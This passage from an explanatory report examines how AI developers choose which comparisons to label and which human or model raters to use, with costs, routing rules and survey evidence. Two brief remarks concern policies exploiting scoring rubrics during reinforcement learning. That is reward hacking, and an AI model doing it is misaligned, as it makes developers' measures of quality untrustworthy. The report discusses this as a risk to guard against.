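Their formula for the Fisher information from one comparison is the earlier one with an extra factor of β²:

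I = β² p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ, where p = σ(β × score gap)

For a given pair, only β² p(1 − p) depends on the rater. This factor is small for a rater who guesses, because β is low, and for one who is almost never wrong, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. It peaks when β times the score gap is about 2.4, so the most informative rater for a pair picks the better answer about 92% of the time. On an easy pair, that may be a less expert rater. The team proves that the most rational rater is not necessarily the most informative, which agrees with Barnett's results.

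In a simulation with 20 raters, the estimation error was 3.30 when both the pair and the rater were random. Choosing only the rater reduced the error to 2.16, choosing only the pair reduced it to 1.48, and choosing both reduced it to 1.25. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the pair.

The pattern changed when the team used PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of answers from many language models. For each method, they collected 5,000 simulated labels, trained a reward model on them, and used the model to pick the best of the two to four stored answers to each question. The table shows the average human score, out of 100, of the picked answers.

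| What the algorithm chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Rater only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pair only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (both random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both beat random choice by 1.0 point with batches of 50 and by 0.5 points with batches of 100. Choosing only the rater beat random choice with batches of 50 but did slightly worse with batches of 100. The gains were larger on some tests of reward-model accuracy. With batches of 50, for instance, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 90.6% on an easy set of comparisons from AlpacaEval, but only from 55.8% to 59.0% on C++ code.

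The experiment also treated 14 groups of PRISM users, rather than individual people, as its raters. Before selecting, the team used existing comparisons to estimate how reliable each group was on each of 22 topics. Every stored comparison comes from a single user, so the dataset doesn't show what someone from another group would have chosen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer sent the same pair to a different person.

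| Rule | Does β vary by question? | Does it choose the pair too? | Does it count cost? | Raters in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest β (Daniels-Koch and Freedman) | Yes | By a separate rule | No | 4 simulated |
| Greedy (Barnett and colleagues) | No | No | No | 21 simulated |
| ATS (Freedman and colleagues) | No | No, but it can choose not to ask | Yes | 3 simulated |
| D-optimal (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, by topic | Yes | No | 20 simulated; 14 groups of real users |

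### When raters want different things

All four rules assume that raters would agree if none of them made mistakes. Suppose instead that 60% of raters prefer advice that ends with a clear recommendation and 40% prefer advice that leaves the decision to the reader. Each rater picks the kind they prefer 88% of the time. With raters chosen at random, the clear recommendation wins 58% of comparisons, so a reward model learns a small score gap of about 0.3.

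An algorithm that estimates reliability would treat the majority's choice as correct. Raters in the minority match that choice only 12% of the time, which corresponds to a negative β. The models usually don't allow negative values, so the algorithm would set these raters' β to zero and stop sending them comparisons. The clear recommendation would then win 88% of comparisons, and the learned gap would grow to 2. The labels would look much less noisy, but the reward model would no longer reflect the preferences of 40% of the raters.

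Freedman and colleagues set aside differences in values, but they warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness constraints on who gets asked.

Asking people the same question again can help separate taste from error. A person with an unusual preference should make the same choice later, while a careless one may not. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If each person were equally consistent on every pair, each choice would match their usual preference about 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree on only 68% of comparisons, so a similar rate of agreement between raters is not evidence that they want different things. The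 test covered only 75 comparisons, all about how a model should use what it remembers about a user, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

Raters can also share a bias, which makes them look more reliable than they are. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters usually preferred higher-quality answers, but these were often longer too. The team had returning raters judge 300 pairs again after reversing which answer was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the better answers' advantage over chance. Raters who all favour longer answers agree with one another, so an algorithm that measures reliability by agreement would give them a high β.

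If the goal is to represent a population, the best rater may be someone whose views are missing from the data. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that assuming a single correct label doesn't suit subjective tasks, and describes methods that choose raters for representativeness and diversity. It also treats deciding between a person and a language model as part of choosing a rater.

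In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues say that developers must first decide what to estimate, such as an average preference, each group's preferences, or each individual's. They describe the differences between PRISM users as "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance". Yet in a 2024 experiment, they modelled the differences between groups of PRISM users as differences in reliability. A developer could reasonably do this for questions with a correct answer, such as whether code works, but would need a different model for questions of tone or politics.

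### How labs and vendors choose people

For its 2022 model InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they ranked answers and flagged sensitive text. Researchers compared the results with their own judgements and aimed for about 75% agreement on each task. They also graded the applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts.

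That was a demanding standard, given that OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other on only 73% of one set of comparisons in the Reddit project. Short tests are also imprecise. On a test of 50 comparisons with a pass mark of 38, someone who agrees with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has a 22% chance of passing, and someone who agrees 80% of the time has a 19% chance of failing. Such tests also select people who share the researchers' tastes, so they have the same difficulty with values as an estimate of β.

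Anthropic used a looser method for the assistant that Bai and colleagues described in 2022. Researchers chose crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking their conversations with the model, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers, and later found that the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers make such choices very differently and often explain them incompletely or not at all.

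Vendors have since shifted towards hiring experts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), Scale AI first used a large workforce for simple labelling, then gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. OpenAI began relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which once used AI to recruit technology workers and now finds experts to help AI companies. Surge AI's leaked list of permitted websites set rules for how its workers did their jobs but did not include how the company chose them.

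A degree is only a rough substitute for measured reliability. *JudgmentBench* cites earlier evidence that novices and experienced raters can be about equally reliable when they compare two items rather than score each one separately. It also found large differences between individual raters. A vendor that relies mainly on credentials may therefore pay more for experts on tasks where expertise gives no advantage, and miss differences between people with the same qualifications.

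Vendors also check people after hiring them. Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding* summarises a Business Insider report in which five contractors on OpenAI projects said the vendor Handshake AI had suspended their accounts without warning. Handshake told one contractor that they had broken at least one of three requirements, including rules on credential discrepancies and time spent on tasks. Four of the five said Handshake had not paid them for their work. The account suggests that Handshake monitors individual workers, but such a vague explanation makes it hard for a worker to correct a mistake.

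Raters can also lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, which cites *Wired*, reports that more than 200 people working on Gemini and Google's AI search summaries were laid off. Some heard that their project was winding down, while others suspected that complaints about pay and conditions were the reason. High turnover would make per-query selection less useful, because an estimate of someone's reliability can't be used once that person has left.

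### The OpenAI contractors who used AI

In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. The passage of the report quoted in Slashdot's post of the same title (2026) attributes the firings to training companies that work for OpenAI, though some later headlines said that OpenAI fired the contractors.

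Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) says these agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for using AI to take shortcuts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that the fired contractors had used AI to complete evaluation tasks. Internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. The ban on detectors may be meant to stop workers pasting confidential material into outside tools.

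When a contractor copies a chatbot's verdict, OpenAI pays the human rate for a judge model's label. An algorithm that estimates reliability from agreement could make this worse. Suppose five people judge every pair, and three of them secretly use the same chatbot. Those three always agree, so they always form the majority and appear perfectly reliable. If the two honest raters agree with the chatbot 65% of the time, they appear much less reliable, and a rule that favours the highest β would send all the work to the three who are cheating. Audits of how people work can catch this, but statistics based only on their choices may not.

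### Screening compared with choosing a rater for each query

All of these practices determine who works as a rater, not who rates each comparison. Labs and vendors test applicants, review their credentials, audit their work and remove some raters. No public account of a frontier lab's data collection describes an algorithm that estimates which available rater would be most informative about a particular pair.

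Screening may provide most of the benefit, depending on how raters differ. In the earlier example, a rater with β = 2 provides 0.47 bits per label and one with β = 0.5 provides 0.04. Choosing at random from an equal mix gives an average of 0.26 bits. If the same people are reliable on every topic, a good entrance test raises this to 0.47, and per-query selection can add nothing more.

Now suppose half the raters are nurses and half are lawyers, each with β = 2 in their own field and 0.5 in the other. If the prompts are split evenly between the fields, everyone has the same average reliability, so an overall test can't help. Sending each prompt to someone in the right field raises the average from 0.26 to 0.47. A vendor could do this by matching job titles to topics, without estimating anyone's β. The shift towards experts makes such matching possible, but little is public about how vendors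 assign individual tasks.

An algorithm that chose between people with similar qualifications would need detailed records:

- **Identity:** a stable identifier for the rater on every label, which could be a pseudonym.
- **Overlap:** some pairs that several raters judge, or that researchers have already judged.
- **Topic:** enough judgements by each rater in each subject.
- **Repeats:** some questions that the same rater answers twice, to separate unusual tastes from mistakes.
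- **Price and availability:** how much each rater costs and who is working when the algorithm makes its choice.

When several raters label the same pairs, we can estimate each rater's reliability without known correct answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that alternates between estimating the true preference for each pair and estimating how often each rater reports it correctly. The method assumes that a true preference exists, and it requires a record of which rater gave each label, so it can't be used on a dataset that contains only the majority's choice.

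Estimating β also takes a lot of data. If someone picks the better answer in 70 of 100 test comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 61% to 79%, and the estimates of β at those two ends differ by a factor of three. Getting even this precision for each of PRISM's 22 topics would take 2,200 test comparisons per person. Grouping people, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces the number of comparisons needed but loses some of the differences between people that the algorithm is supposed to use.

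Privacy may also limit overlap. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. Sending each prompt to five people instead of one would improve estimates of reliability but expose the user's information to four more people.

It is not publicly known whether labs receive records of individual raters from their vendors. OpenAI had them for InstructGPT because its researchers tested the contractors themselves. Vendors that suspend people over credentials or working speed must keep some records of this kind, and a lab could ask for pseudonymous identifiers in its contract. A vendor might be reluctant, since a client that knew who the best raters were could try to hire them directly.

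## What labels cost and when selection pays

A selection algorithm pays for itself if the labels it avoids would have cost more than running it. That depends mostly on the price of a label, and a comparison by a lawyer can cost thousands of times as much as one by a judge model. At $20 a label, halving the number of labels frees tens of thousands of dollars to spend on each round of selection, but at one cent a label, the same reduction would not save enough to pay for an hour of an engineer's time.

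### The price of a comparison

Labs and vendors rarely publish a price per comparison. Lambert's textbook gives round figures of a dollar or more for a human comparison, sometimes above ten dollars, and less than a cent for one by a model such as GPT-4o. More recent sources give hourly pay. Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025), a post on a recruiting company's blog, lists $15 to $25 an hour for general annotators in the US and about $50 to $65 for specialists who compare answers about code. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertise much higher rates for experts, with up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

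Pay varies by platform as well as by profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks these vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, in the typical job category, the best-paying platform offered US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the median offer ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Jobs in the same category may need very different skills, so a lab can't assume that a cheaper platform sells the same labels.

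Converting hourly pay into a price per label also requires the time per comparison and the vendor's share. The vendor Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). At that ratio, a lab pays $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a worker. The times in this table are assumptions.

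| Comparison | Pay per hour | Assumed time | Estimated price to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short chatbot answers, general annotator | $20 | 5 minutes | $2.50 |
| Two programs, coding specialist | $58 | 15 minutes | $22 |
| Two pieces of legal advice, attorney at the top rate | $400 | 30 minutes | $300 |

Sending each pair to three raters, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2-Preference, would triple these prices.

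Geng and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3's preference data cost roughly $10,000, or a little under four cents for each of about 270,000 pairs. This is higher than Lambert's figure partly because GPT-4o scored four answers per prompt on several qualities, rather than judging two answers once.

### Spending on people and on compute

The most quoted estimate, which Lu attributes to a 2025 investigation by *Time*, is that each major lab spends about $1 billion a year on human-generated data. Mercor's revenue is a partial check on that estimate. 茄子 reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from AI model developers. Mercor's sales to labs were therefore about $560 million in six months. Because it competes with Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, a total of several billion dollars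 a year across the industry is plausible, but these figures don't show how much any one lab spends.

Chinese labs appear to spend less, at least with American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. The estimate excludes any spending with Chinese vendors.

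Preference comparisons are only part of this spending, and perhaps a small part. A billion dollars would buy 50 million comparisons at $20 each, about 36 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. Labs also buy worked examples, grading criteria, model evaluations and simulated workplaces where agents can practise. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the business news site 虎嗅网, reports that in China a record of how someone used an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a full record of someone carrying out a work task can fetch about 10,000 yuan. The article adds that model developers have begun to calculate the return on such purchases. They run ablations, training with and without a batch of data to see what it contributes, and they blacklist suppliers whose data proves messy. This is also a form of data selection, but it chooses between suppliers, and only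 after the lab has paid for a batch.

The best figures for compute come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives $7.33 billion for all of 2025.

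If Anthropic spent the estimated $1 billion a year on human data, that equaled about 14% of its compute bill in 2025 and less than 6% in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because the compute bill covers serving customers as well as training.

### The break-even rule

Suppose random choice would need n labels at price c to reach some level of quality, and a selection rule reaches it with n/k labels. The rule avoids n − n/k labels, which saves nc(1 − 1/k). If the algorithm chooses in R rounds, and each round adds a cost A in compute and delay, selection pays when

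nc(1 − 1/k) > R × A

With 100,000 labels at $20 each, k = 2 and 20 rounds, the saving is $1 million, so the developer can spend up to $50,000 a round on selection. With judge labels at one cent each, the saving is $500, or $25 a round. The next table keeps the same number of labels and rounds but uses different values of k, taken from results in earlier sections.

| Result | Labels saved | k | Most a round can cost, at $20 a label | Most a round can cost, at one cent a label |
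|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Is Hard to Beat*, no consistent gain | 0% | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Melo and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 33% | 1.5 | $33,000 | $16.50 |
| Example above | 50% | 2 | $50,000 | $25 |
| Melo and colleagues, news summaries | 68% | 3.1 | $68,000 | $34 |
| Asghari and colleagues, measured | 90% | 10 | $90,000 | $45 |
| Asghari and colleagues, projected | 99.9% | 1,000 | $99,900 | $49.95 |

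The saving levels off quickly because no rule can save more than the whole labelling budget. In this example, going from k = 1 to k = 2 saves $1 million, going from 2 to 10 saves another $800,000, and going from 10 to 1,000 saves less than $200,000 more. For a developer deciding whether to use selection, whether k is nearer 1 or 2 therefore matters much more than whether the 1,000-fold projection is right. The formula leaves out the benefit to a developer who keeps the budget fixed and wants a better model. A very large k would matter more in that case, because selected labels might reach a quality that no affordable number of random labels could.

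The tenfold saving also came partly from frequent updates rather than from the selection rule, and frequent updates require many rounds. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 took about 313 rounds. If conventional training needed 200,000 labels at $20 each, the saving would be $3.6 million, or about $11,500 a round, which is probably more than enough to pay for the computing. But if human raters took one working day per batch, the project would take more than a year.

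#### What a round costs

The added compute has two parts. Some of it, such as retraining the ensemble, is a cost per round. The rest grows with the number of labels, because the policy has to write extra candidate answers for the algorithm to choose from. Let g be the cost of the extra candidates for each label. If this is the only added cost, the developer saves nc(1 − 1/k) on labels and spends gn/k on candidates, so selection pays when

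c(k − 1) > g

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers instead of two, each 1,000 tokens long, at an assumed $20 per million tokens. The 14 extra answers cost 28 cents. Selection then saves money only if a label costs more than 28 cents when k = 2, or more than about three cents when k = 10. A coding specialist's label costs far more than both thresholds, and a one-cent judge label costs less than both. However, g is close to zero if the developer needs the candidates anyway, as Asghari and colleagues did to train the policy.

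For human labels, the computation for selection is unlikely to be the obstacle. Even the 20.2-fold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* added only about three minutes per cycle with small models, although generating candidates from a frontier model would take more computation.

Delay can be much more expensive. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost an average of about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a thousandth of that capacity sat idle for a day while a training run waited for labels, the loss would be about $49,000, almost the entire allowance for a round in the example. A lab would try to give the idle machines other work, but capacity was not plentiful. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter alone.

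Only the delay that selection adds to the existing schedule matters, though. Selection adds almost no delay if a vendor already delivers six weekly batches and the algorithm can rank the next week's candidates over a weekend. But if the lab would otherwise have bought all the labels in one batch, each additional round might add a week.

Building and testing the system adds a one-off cost. If it takes $500,000 of engineers' time, that uses up half of the $1 million saved in the first project, though later projects could reuse the system. With one-cent labels, the savings would never cover this cost.

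#### When experts are scarce

Expert labels cost more, so selection can save money even when a lab needs fewer of them. Suppose a lab needs 2,000 comparisons of legal advice at $300 each. That is one-fiftieth as many labels as in the first example, but halving the number still saves $300,000, or $75,000 for each of four rounds.

Selection can also save time when there are few experts. If 25 suitable lawyers each have ten hours a week, and a comparison takes half an hour, the lab gets 500 labels a week. Collecting enough labels would take four weeks with random choice and two with a rule where k = 2. The formula can treat the time saved as a negative delay cost. But k is least certain here, because none of the savings in the table comes from expert comparisons, and a batch of a few hundred labels gives an ensemble little to learn from before it has to choose the next batch.

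### Judge models, principles and rubrics

A developer with a cheap judge can label first and select afterwards. Scoring 30 answers at one cent each costs 30 cents a prompt. The developer can then pick a pair with whatever quality gap it wants, without needing an ensemble to predict the scores. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its reasoning model R1 describes something like this. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judge models can favour one position. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. Meta filtered Llama 3's comparisons in a similar way, but had to pay raters for every pair it discarded.

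Anthropic was an early user of judge models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave a model a prompt, two answers and a principle from a written list, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. The model's judgements replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company hasn't said what share of its rankings come from Claude rather than people, and its system card still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

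Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, went further in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own answers using rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. Some rubrics described general values, some were meant to stop the model from exploiting the scoring, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot also kept updating the model's judgement using tasks with checkable answers. In this system, people mainly write criteria and supply the initial data for training the model to judge.

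Reporting on vendors suggests that writing criteria has become a large part of human data work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows Katya, a worker who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. According to the article, AI companies have spent billions of dollars in total on professionals who write such standards, because finance work and advertising copy can't be tested the way a program can be tested by running it.

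A rubric is expensive to write, but it can be reused on new answers, while a comparison applies only to the two answers compared. Katya first heard of the work through an advert offering at least $45 an hour. At that rate, with Mercor's margin, a rubric that takes three hours costs the lab about $200, the same as ten $20 comparisons. Those ten comparisons cover answers from one version of the policy, whereas a judge model can apply the rubric to every answer that later versions produce. If it scores 100 answers, the human share of the cost is $2 per answer. The lab can also retrain as often as it likes without going back to the expert.

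This moves the selection decision earlier. The developer chooses which prompts should get a $200 rubric instead of choosing between thousands of pairs, and a mistake wastes more money. Many of the rules for choosing prompts could apply here, but a pass-rate filter can't show that a task is too easy or too hard until there is a way to grade attempts at it, which the rubric provides. A developer could first get a rough estimate by having a judge model score a few answers to each prompt without a rubric, then commission rubrics for the prompts where the scores vary.

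Rubrics and automatic checks can also be wrong. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark with automatic tests, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks in a spot check had substantive problems. A private rubric that a contractor wrote in an afternoon gets much less scrutiny than a benchmark like this, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards anything the rubric rewards by mistake.

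The same goes for judge models in general. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but it doesn't remove a bias such as a judge's preference for long answers. The judge in the 30-model experiment matched human choices 62.7% of the time, so each verdict gives about 0.05 bits of information about what a person would choose. That is good value at a cent per verdict. But the judge ran without random sampling, so running it on the same pair a hundred times would cost a dollar and still give about 0.05 bits.

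Human labels therefore become a way to correct the judge, as in the project that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes. Judge models worked from almost the same guidelines as the human annotators. For each new pair, the system showed the judge up to eight comparisons retrieved from a trusted "gold" set, with notes on each, such as the type of task and how controversial it was. One carefully made gold example could influence many machine labels, so it might justify a higher price than an ordinary comparison. In the final stage, the team used models with web search for harder cases.

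### Deciding which pairs go to people

If judge models are good at some comparisons and poor at others, a developer can split the work between them and human raters. Researchers call this routing. Suppose a person would label a pair correctly with probability h and a judge model with probability q, and a wrong label does damage worth L dollars. Sending the pair to the person makes sense if the expected damage it avoids is greater than the difference in price:

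(h − q)L > price of human label − price of judge label

Assume a human label costs $20 and is right 90% of the time (h), while a judge label costs one cent. If the judge is right 85% of the time (q), the human label is worth buying when a wrong label would do more than about $400 of damage (L). If q is 60%, that threshold falls to about $67. In practice, q is hard to estimate before anyone has labelled the pair, and L is hard to estimate because a reward model learns from all its labels together.

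In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems by predicting how well a whole mixture of human and model labels will train a reward model. They collected both kinds of label for about 10,000 pairs and trained reward models on many different mixtures. They then trained a second model to predict a reward model's performance from the features of the pairs assigned human labels. Their router searches for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The mixtures it chose produced better reward models than human or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests.

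The method needs a set of pairs labelled by both people and the judge, and many training runs, before it saves anything. The developer would also have to repeat at least part of this when it changes judges, since a better judge needs human labels on different pairs.

A simpler option is to have the judge label every pair and send a pair to a person when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites Cascaded Selective Evaluation, a version of this that sets the threshold to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. The paper itself studies when to consult another judge model and which one to consult. It warns that a router must use only information available before the next judge answers, and that a judge with a different name or prompt can be close to a copy of one already consulted. Judges that share a bias will agree confidently,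 so a router that relies on their agreement will not send the pair to a person.

Escalation also needs a random sample, because if people see only the pairs on which the judge is unsure, the developer never finds out how often the judge is confident and wrong. Having people label 1,000 random pairs at $20 each costs $20,000, and if the judge agrees with them on 80% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. For a project of 100,000 pairs, the developer could add 9,000 human labels on doubtful pairs and spend about $200,000 in total, instead of $2 million for human labels on every pair. Active selection is then easiest to justify for those 9,000 labels, because they cost far more than the judge's labels.

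There is some evidence that companies use routing in production, though not for preference data. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels items in an online retail business according to written rules. It estimates whether a quick model answer will do, whether a model that reasons at length is likely to help, or whether both would be unreliable. Items in the last group go to a person, whose label becomes reference data for improving the system. The system treats human review as correct, which is reasonable when a rule determines the label but much less so when two people prefer different answers.

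Language model developers have publicly described mixing human and machine labels, but not deciding item by item which kind to use. In 2022, Anthropic divided labeling between people and a model by subject. Miranda and colleagues' paper came largely from Ai2, but Ai2's Tülu 3, released within weeks of it, used GPT-4o for its new comparisons instead of a router.

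## Why published methods rarely appear in lab practice

At $20 a label, even a selection rule that saves a third of the labels could pay for itself, so cost alone doesn't explain why labs rarely mention such rules when describing how they collect preference data. The methods may not work well enough or suit the way labs buy labels, or labs may use them without saying so. Two surveys of practitioners in the wider field offer some evidence, as do two projects that used active selection for purposes other than training a chatbot.

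### What practitioners say

Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on natural language processing. They asked about active learning, the general term for letting a model choose which examples people label. Of the 120 respondents who had run short of labelled data and tried some computational remedy, 63 had used active learning. The other 57 could give several reasons for not using it. About half (49%) said they had too little expertise, 37% did not want the overhead of setting it up, and 32% knew of no suitable tool. A quarter doubted that it would reduce labelling costs. (The paper's text puts this last figure at 14%, but its table of responses shows that 14 is the number of people.)

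People who had not used active learning gave similar reasons sixteen years earlier. In *A Web Survey on the Use of Active Learning* (Tomanek and Olsson, 2009), 11 of 54 respondents (20%) had used it to support labelling. The paper's percentages for the other 43 people's reasons appear to be shares of 73 answers, so the table converts them into approximate shares of people.

| Reason for not using active learning | 2009, 43 non-users (converted) | 2025, 57 non-users |
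|---|---|---|
| Had never heard of it | 19% | 25% |
| Too little knowledge or expertise | 44% | 49% |
| Overhead of building or setting it up | 30% | 37% |
| Did not suit the project | 33% | 9% |
| Doubted that it would work or save effort | 35% | 25% |

The biggest change is a fall in the share of respondents who said active learning didn't suit their project. In 2009, these respondents often wanted a dataset for several purposes, and selection would have made it unrepresentative. The later survey listed sampling bias as a separate reason, which 18% chose, so some of the fall may come from the change in the questionnaire.

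Use of active learning has probably grown, but by less than the rise from 20% to 53% suggests. The 53% excludes respondents who had never run short of data or had tried no computational remedy. Of all 144 respondents in the later survey, 48 (33%) had used active learning with human annotators, which is closer to what Tomanek and Olsson asked about. Romberg and colleagues also emailed about 600 people who had published on active learning, and 33 respondents came to the survey through personal invitations. Without those 33, the 53% falls to 40%. Most respondents worked in academia, Europeans were overrepresented, and neither survey was designed to sample frontier labs.

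The later survey also covers 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling. For 28 of them, the respondent would use active learning again, although people with bad experiences may have been less likely to take part. Only two of the 33 projects used models with more than a billion parameters. Most used small models such as BERT, a 2018 language model commonly adapted to sort texts into categories. Across all 48 projects, including older ones, that kind of sorting was the most common task, and nobody chose language generation.

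The industry and government projects in the survey labelled about 2,300 items each on average, whereas Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. The survey is therefore good evidence that active learning satisfies many people who train small classifiers, but weak evidence about collecting preferences for a chatbot. The most common explanation in the survey, a lack of expertise, is also unlikely to apply to a frontier lab, since OpenAI had built an active-learning system by 2022.

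### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to flag sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In a sample of users' prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats.

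OpenAI chose what to label in repeated cycles:

1. It drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information, and had its latest classifier score every text.
2. It selected texts for labelling in three ways at once. Some came at random, some had a high score in one of the categories, and some had a score close to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure.
3. It combined the three sets and reweighted them by the square root of the number of samples with the same metadata. A group with 100 times as many samples as another would get only ten times the weight, which kept the selection varied.
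4. Annotators labelled the selected texts, and OpenAI used the results to improve the classifier for the next cycle.

OpenAI changed the mix of the three kinds of selection over time, depending on the traffic and on which categories most needed work. Markov and colleagues report that active learning found up to 22 times as many undesired texts and improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times. These are best cases, but they are much larger than most gains reported for preference data. For self-harm, finding 22 times as many would turn the four examples in 10,000 into 88.

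Selection has less to gain on preference data than in content moderation, in large part because moderation looks for rare cases, so a random comparison is usually more informative than a random moderation label. If 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, the label on a random prompt has an entropy of only 0.005 bits, because the answer is almost always no. If raters would split 73 to 27 on a typical pair of chatbot answers, the label has an entropy of 0.84 bits. The maximum for either label is 1 bit, so selection could raise the entropy of moderation labels almost 200-fold but that of preference labels by less than a fifth. Entropy includes noise, however, so a good selection rule could still make preference labels more useful by avoiding pairs on which people simply differ.

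The task also made selection easy to run. The classifier already gave every text a score, so OpenAI could find likely violations and doubtful cases without an ensemble. Each item was an existing text, so the system did not have to generate candidates. Annotators followed detailed written definitions, and OpenAI held regular sessions to settle borderline cases, so labels could resolve more of the classifier's uncertainty. The randomly chosen texts also kept part of the data close to real traffic.

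OpenAI used models to choose which labels to check. It split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. OpenAI flagged the examples where a model disagreed with the existing label. Staff then audited a random portion of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, annotators redid the whole flagged set. This method would be harder to use on preference data, where an unexpected label may only mean that the rater has unusual taste.

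### Chatbot Arena's choice of models

Chatbot Arena uses visitors' votes to rank models, and its designers wanted to spend those votes where they would most reduce the uncertainty about which model wins. They chose each pair of models a with probability proportional to

√(vₐ/nₐ) − √(vₐ/(nₐ + 1))

where nₐ is the number of votes on the pair so far and vₐ is the estimated variance of its results. The first term is proportional to the width of the current confidence interval, and the second to the width after one more vote, so the difference is the expected reduction. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear next.

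Choosing pairs unevenly could distort the ranking, so when the website calculates the scores, it divides each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair. If one pair was four times as likely to appear as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. This correction can't be used with a rule that always takes the highest-ranked candidates, because the others have no chance of being selected.

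According to *Chatbot Arena*, the sampling algorithm improved efficiency "sometimes to a large degree". It was also easy to use. The website can update the formula from running totals for each pair of models, without retraining. Visitors are already there, so nobody has to pause a training run or reschedule a workforce. Many of the models are fixed versions, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, so old votes still describe the same model, unlike votes on a policy in training, which changes after every update.

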